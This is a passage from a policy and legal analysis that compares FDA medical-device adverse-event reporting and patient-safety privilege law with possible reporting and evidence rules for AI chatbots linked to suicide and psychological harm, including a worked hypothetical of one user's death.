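Reports that were nearly six months late or more outnumbered other late reports by two to one. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so FDA could probably reduce late reporting considerably by pursuing a few companies. The study can't detect manufacturers that entered false dates or never reported at all, so its figures are more likely to understate reporting failures than overstate them.

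Event categories can also mislead. MedTech Dive notes that device makers have often filed deaths as injuries or malfunctions, which hides them from anyone who searches only for deaths. A chatbot operator would be similarly tempted to record a suicide as a "crisis event" with an unknown outcome.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes researchers who argue, in an editorial published with the study, that MAUDE can only supplement active surveillance, in which investigators look for harm in routine health records instead of waiting for reports. This would be difficult to do for chatbots because hospital records seldom mention that a patient had been talking to one, but emergency departments could start by asking patients whether they had.

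### Reports that the public couldn't see

For about two decades, FDA let some device makers skip individual reports. Under a programme called alternative summary reporting, they sent the agency a spreadsheet every quarter, and the events were left out of MAUDE, the public database. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, which exposed the programme's scale, found that makers had used it to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017. Over a million reports, from about 15 years, were in a database that only FDA could open. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing an instrument could have concluded that it rarely failed.

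FDA defended the programme as an efficient way to review events it already understood. This defence has some merit, because an analyst learns very little from the thousandth report of a familiar fault. But outsiders couldn't check whether the faults were familiar or whether their number was growing. FDA ended the programme in 2019. It kept a newer scheme in which makers summarise less serious malfunctions every quarter. This scheme excludes deaths and serious injuries, and its data is public, according to Medical Device Developments' *Learn from failure*.

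A new BMJ study, described in Kenner (2026), *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, found that FDA had continued summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. Part 803 allows this by letting the agency exempt a company in writing or change how often it reports. Of the summaries in the study, 57% identified no device or use problem, 38% gave "insufficient information" as the problem, and 11% wrongly described themselves as covering a single event. That last error alone left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

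California's annual count of referral notifications is also a summary report, but a much less informative one, because the device summaries at least covered injuries and malfunctions.

### Reports on AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, examined MAUDE reports on 823 devices that use AI. It found 943 reports, nearly all of them about a few products. It concluded that the present system is inadequate for such devices, partly because a report about one fault in one machine doesn't capture gradual problems, such as a model losing accuracy when its patients differ from those in its training data.

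A second study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered AI devices cleared up to July 2023. It found that 5.2% had a reported adverse event and 5.8% had been recalled, so at least some devices were recalled without a reported event. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, since many only help a doctor read a scan, or their errors may be harder to notice. If the software and the doctor both miss a tumour, the doctor may never learn that the software was wrong.

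The second explanation applies to chatbots. A patient can see that an insulin pump has stopped, but someone whom a chatbot has gradually persuaded to distrust her family may think that only the chatbot understands her.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's rules for medical devices set shorter deadlines. A maker must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, a death or an unexpected serious decline in health within 10 days, and a serious threat to public health within two days. The AI Act's deadlines for deaths and harm to health follow the same pattern. If the maker heard of the woman's case on 15 March, it would have had to report it to the authorities by 25 March, about three weeks earlier than in the United States.

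The EU's definitions also fit mental illness better. An incident counts as serious if it led, or might have led, to a serious decline in someone's health, even a temporary one, so a psychotic episode from which the patient recovers could qualify. Makers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents, even if no single one would need a report. This duty could apply if a chatbot update left thousands of users slightly more isolated.

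Great Britain adopted similar deadlines and trend reports in June 2025. Its Yellow Card scheme also takes reports on medical devices directly from patients and relatives. The EU, British and US rules all still depend on what the maker intends its product to do. The FDA publishes far more of its individual reports than either the EU or Britain.

### What would work for chatbots

The low reporting threshold, which requires only suspicion, is the feature most worth copying. Nobody can prove from one case that a chatbot caused a suicide, so a rule that required proof would produce no reports. Part 803 also separates reporting from blame, since a report isn't necessarily an admission that the device contributed to the event. The drawback is that many reports turn out to mean little, as they do in the device system.

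But the threshold can apply only to known deaths and serious harm, not to every alarming conversation. In the study by Everhart and colleagues, manufacturers filed about 25,000 reports a week for all medical devices. OpenAI's estimates imply that around 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Filing a separate report on each of them would produce more than fifty times as many reports for one product as manufacturers filed for all devices.

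Fixed deadlines would also work, as long as they don't depend on when someone opens a message. An operator could have, say, three days to review any message in which a user describes a suicide attempt or a relative describes a death. The reporting deadline would run from the end of that period, even if nobody had read the message.

Malfunction reporting transfers best to AI systems where the regulator lists the faults in advance, such as a crisis message that failed to appear, a classifier that stopped running, a link that led to a closed helpline, or a release of the wrong version. An operator could report these faults within days, without a transcript, a judgement about cause or any user's name. Malfunctions made up about 65% of the reports in the BMJ study of late reporting and deaths about 0.3%, so a regulator that collected only death reports would have very little to learn from.

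The definition of serious injury would have to expand to include psychosis, a psychiatric hospital stay and other grave psychological harm, even if temporary. The duty to report shouldn't depend on intended use, as it does for medical devices. The state chatbot laws already define the products they cover mostly by function, and a reporting duty could use the same definitions so that an operator couldn't escape it by rewriting an advertisement.

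Some kind of summary reporting seems unavoidable for services with hundreds of millions of users. The FDA's history suggests limiting it to minor, well-understood events and publishing the summaries and the name of every company allowed to file them. A death or serious injury would still need its own report.

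## Should incident records be protected from use in court?

An operator that reports a death to a regulator may also be giving evidence to the family's lawyers. Hospitals and patients have argued for decades about whether the law should prevent this. Supporters of protection say people describe their mistakes candidly only if nobody can use the description against them, while opponents say it hides what injured families most need to know. For chatbots, the best compromise is probably to let courts use the facts and protect only the later analysis of causes, although the evidence that protection improves safety is weak.

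The case for protection goes back largely to *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, which estimated that preventable errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year. It warned that fear of legal discovery could discourage hospitals from looking for errors. Similarly, an engineer who suspects that her change to a classifier contributed to a death may tell a colleague, but she is less likely to put it in a record that a jury could read.

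The case against protecting incident records is that the company already holds nearly all the evidence. Florida voters found this argument persuasive in 2004, when more than 80% of them approved a constitutional right for patients to see a hospital's records of "any adverse medical incident".

### Four kinds of protection

| Model | What it protects | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Device reports (21 CFR 803.16) | The maker's right to deny that its report admits fault | A claimant can ask the court to admit the report |
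| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Hospitals' safety reviews, from nearly all legal proceedings | A claimant can get the medical record and other records kept separately |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | The person who reports, from some penalties | The regulator can still find a violation, and passengers can sue |
| SB 1119 audits | Reports sent to the attorney general, from public release | The attorney general can use them for enforcement |

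The device rule is the weakest of the four. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.803.16*, a report "is not necessarily an admission" that the device or the company caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that it is one. OpenJurist's *21 USC 379v* contains a similar rule for food, drugs, cosmetics and other products that the FDA regulates, but neither rule keeps a report out of court.

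*The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* (Brazil, Marshall and Abracen, 2001) found few published rulings, but most of them let claimants use makers' reports. Courts usually admitted the reports to show what the company knew, not what caused the injury. In *Worsham v. A.H. Robins* (1984), a woman who had needed a hysterectomy after using the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, relied partly on ten reports that its maker had filed. She eventually obtained a judgment of $1 million. But not filing reports is risky too. A company that has filed no reports of an injury can argue that it didn't know of the risk, but this defence fails if the claimant shows that somebody had told it.

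Congress gave hospitals and doctors stronger protection when they report someone else's device. Nobody can use their reports in a private lawsuit unless the reporter knew that the information was false. A chatbot law could give the same protection to a therapist or helpline that reports a chatbot, and apply only the no-admission rule to the operator's own reports.

The 2005 act goes much further. A hospital can collect information about errors and near misses in an internal system and send it to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies reports from many hospitals. The act calls this information "patient safety work product", and the U.S. Code's *§ 299b–22* makes it privileged, so a court can't order the hospital to produce it or admit it as evidence. It is also confidential, so the hospital generally can't release it voluntarily and can be fined if it does. The exceptions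 are narrow. For example, a criminal court can use the information only after a judge has read it privately and found that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case, and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

The act doesn't protect medical records, billing information and other original records, or anything the hospital collects or keeps separately from its safety system. A hospital therefore can't make a patient's chart secret by sending a copy to a safety organisation. Most chatbot operators can't use the act because it covers only those licensed or authorised under state law to provide health care.

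Aviation protects people who report safety incidents. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a programme to collect reports of near misses, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes the names from each report before adding it to its database.

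People often call the protection immunity, but it is limited. The FAA can't use the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, which are outside the programme. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, a pilot who has filed a report can avoid a fine or suspension only under certain conditions:

- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.
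- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record, and none of these rules prevents an injured passenger from suing. A similar scheme for chatbots would therefore suit near misses, such as a night when the crisis card failed but nobody was hurt, rather than deaths. It might also attract fewer reports, because software engineers have no licence to protect and mostly fear losing their jobs, which a regulator's promise doesn't cover.

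Under SB 1119, the audit reports that the attorney general can obtain for cause stay confidential, but the attorney general may use them for enforcement. In the text from GovBuddy, the operator may make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and privacy but must explain why. An earlier draft would have sent the attorney general every audit report, according to a committee analysis listed under GovBuddy.

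The legislature says it made the reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information, not to encourage candour. The act doesn't address whether a family can demand the operator's own unredacted copy. Its confidentiality clause covers a report "submitted to the Attorney General", so a court would probably let the family's lawyers see the operator's copy, perhaps under a protective order.

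### Where Florida drew the line

*Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017) concerned whether the 2005 act overrode Florida's constitutional right to records. After Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury, her family sued the hospital for negligence and asked for its records of adverse incidents, including those involving other patients. The hospital handed over the reports it had filed with the state and two internal "occurrence reports" about Charles. It withheld other occurrence reports because they were in its patient safety system.

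An appeal court sided with the hospital, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed. State law required hospitals to create and keep adverse incident reports, so a hospital couldn't make them privileged by choosing where to store them. The court quoted a 2016 warning from the US health department that some providers appeared to copy a required record into the protected system, destroy the original and refuse to hand over the copy.

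Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017) asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that any state could now defeat the federal privilege by requiring hospitals to keep or disclose a record. The hospital also said that the trial court's order covered more than 50,000 documents, including root-cause analyses, the kind of self-criticism that Congress most clearly meant to protect. The Supreme Court declined that October, according to SCOTUSblog's *Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc. v. Charles* (2017).

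Later rulings have protected more of this analysis. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Lennox Wiles* (Nordby, 2022), a Florida appeal court held that a safety report an employee wrote twelve days after a baby's difficult birth was privileged. This was because the hospital had sent the report to a patient safety organisation and state law hadn't required the hospital to file it with the state. The family took the case to the Florida Supreme Court, but the parties settled, according to the American Association for Justice's *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023).

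*Charles* had also suggested that a record is privileged only if the hospital created it solely for the safety system. A federal appeals court rejected that test in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (Brasher, 2024). BayCare kept its internal reviews separate from the reports that Florida required, but also used the reviews for purposes such as risk management. The court found nothing in the act that forbids such uses. It sent the case back to the trial judge, who read the files privately and held that they were privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024).

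Together these cases support a workable distinction between records that the law requires, which are open, and voluntary analysis that a hospital keeps separately, which can be privileged. But the distinction helps claimants only where the law requires useful records. None of the state chatbot laws described earlier requires a log of each escalation. If a state copied the 2005 act for chatbots, an operator could put its risk scores and thresholds in a protected system and argue that no law required it to keep them anywhere else. Legislators should therefore require the logs before they protect the analysis, or do both in the same law.

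### Does protection lead to more reporting or safer care?

In 2001 Denmark made incident reporting confidential by law and promised not to punish those who reported. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to a 2003 account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service. The same law also made reporting compulsory, so the rise can't be attributed to protection alone. The increase also doesn't show that flying became safer.

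Evidence on the 2005 act is mostly opinion. In a 2019 study by the US health department's inspector general, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent harm. The hospitals were judging a service they had chosen, and the study didn't compare their injury rates with those of other hospitals.

Fear of lawsuits may not be the main obstacle either. An earlier study by the inspector general, published in 2012, covered Medicare patients harmed in hospital in October 2008. Staff had entered only about 14% of the harmful events in their hospitals' own reporting systems, and in most of the other cases they hadn't thought the event needed reporting. A privilege can't solve that problem, and it wouldn't get a chatbot conversation logged if no detector had flagged it.

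Some evidence favours openness. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors to patients and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters, though claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, surveyed more than 400 hospital staff for a 2013 study and found that hospitals used lawsuits to learn about errors their own systems had missed.

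The strongest predictions that disclosure will cause harm come from groups that could be sued. Parks, in *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, an article for the American Medical Association, warns that disclosure in liability cases can stifle sharing. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida predicted that few providers would write self-critical analysis if a court could order its release. Better evidence would come from comparing the number and frankness of Florida hospitals' internal reviews before and after *Charles* with those in other states.

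Protecting incident records from use in court seems fairly likely to increase reporting, at least where individuals fear punishment, but whether it prevents injuries is much less certain. None of this evidence comes from AI companies. This uncertainty justifies a narrow protection that would do little harm to families if it doesn't work.

### Testing a split rule on one death

In an American lawsuit for damages after a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the probable cause can't be used as evidence, but its investigators' factual reports can. A similar rule for chatbots would leave transcripts and event logs open to discovery but protect the operator's internal analysis of causes.

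Suppose a 19-year-old student talks to a companion chatbot for ten weeks and dies by suicide on 4 April. Her father writes to the operator on 20 April. Three employees investigate and finish a review in May. They conclude that an update on 9 February made the classifier worse at recognising indirect remarks, and that nobody had tested the update on long conversations.

| Record | Status | Reason |
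|---|---|---|
| Her transcript | Open | It is the original record |
| Scores, thresholds, versions and times | Open | The system recorded them automatically |
| An engineer's email of 2 February warning about the update | Open | She wrote it before the death |
| A moderator's note of 30 March on why he alerted nobody | Open | It explains a decision made at the time |
| Interviews with staff in May | Protected | They exist only because of the review |
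| The review's conclusions on cause | Protected | They are the analysis itself |

The father could still build a strong case. His expert could compare the scores before and after 9 February, and the email would show that the company had a warning. His lawyers could also question the engineer under oath about the update, though not about what she told the review. Brasher similarly notes of BayCare's files that the privilege doesn't cover the fact that an adverse incident happened.

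Some material doesn't fit neatly into either category. The reviewers might feed the student's last conversation to the February version 1,000 times and get a harmful reply in 40 runs. They ran this test for the review, but its result is a measurement, and no outsider can repeat it without the February version. The operator should have to either disclose the result or give the father's expert access to that version.

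The operator would lose the protection if it destroyed the logs after learning of the death. With a 30-day deletion schedule, conversations from before 21 March would already be gone when the father's letter arrived, and the operator would not lose protection for that. But if it then let the schedule run, the last two weeks of conversations would be gone by early May, and the father should get the entire review. He shouldn't have to prove that the operator meant to destroy evidence. Rule 37(e) requires that proof for its harshest penalties, but the purpose here is to replace what he lost. For the same reason, the protection should not cover messages that survive only as quotations in the review.

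The operator also shouldn't be able to tell the jury that its review cleared the chatbot and then refuse to produce the review. Courts already apply the same rule to other privileges.

A regulator should be able to read the review, as California's attorney general can read an audit. This would discourage candour somewhat, but probably less than letting a jury read it. The penalties under SB 1119 are small compared with a verdict over a death, which can reach millions of dollars.

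### Objections

Claimants' lawyers could reply that the review might be the only proof that the company understood the danger. This matters most if someone else is harmed later. Suppose the operator finishes its review in May but doesn't reverse the update, and another user dies in August. The review would show what the company knew, as the ten reports did in *Worsham*, so the rule should have an exception that lets the second family see it. A company that promptly fixes the faults it finds has little to fear from this exception. The exception would make some reviewers more guarded, but without it the rule could protect a company that knowingly left a dangerous product in use.

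Operators might object that open logs already give claimants most of what they need, so staff will write cautiously whatever the law says about reviews. They are partly right, and the protection would help them less than a full privilege would. But it would still cover an employee's frank opinion that a colleague had rushed the update, which is what people are most reluctant to put in writing.

Operators can also object that a state's protection might not apply in federal court. Brasher recalls that the same appeals court earlier refused to recognise a privilege for doctors' peer reviews in a federal civil rights case. A state rule would generally apply to an ordinary wrongful-death claim, even in federal court, but not to a claim under federal law. Only Congress could make the protection uniform, and until it does, a careful operator will assume that someone may eventually use the review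 in court.

Privacy advocates worry that lawyers would read the student's most intimate conversations, and that operators might keep every user's transcripts for years to avoid losing the protection. The first problem already exists, because a court can order the operator to produce the transcript. The second is manageable if operators must keep records only after they learn of a death or serious injury, and only for the user involved. Everyone else's conversations would be deleted on schedule.

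The review would contain excerpts from her chats, so the law should also copy the 2005 act's duty of confidentiality and its fines for improper disclosure. It would need one exception, allowing the operator to tell her father what it found, because the rule is meant to encourage honesty.
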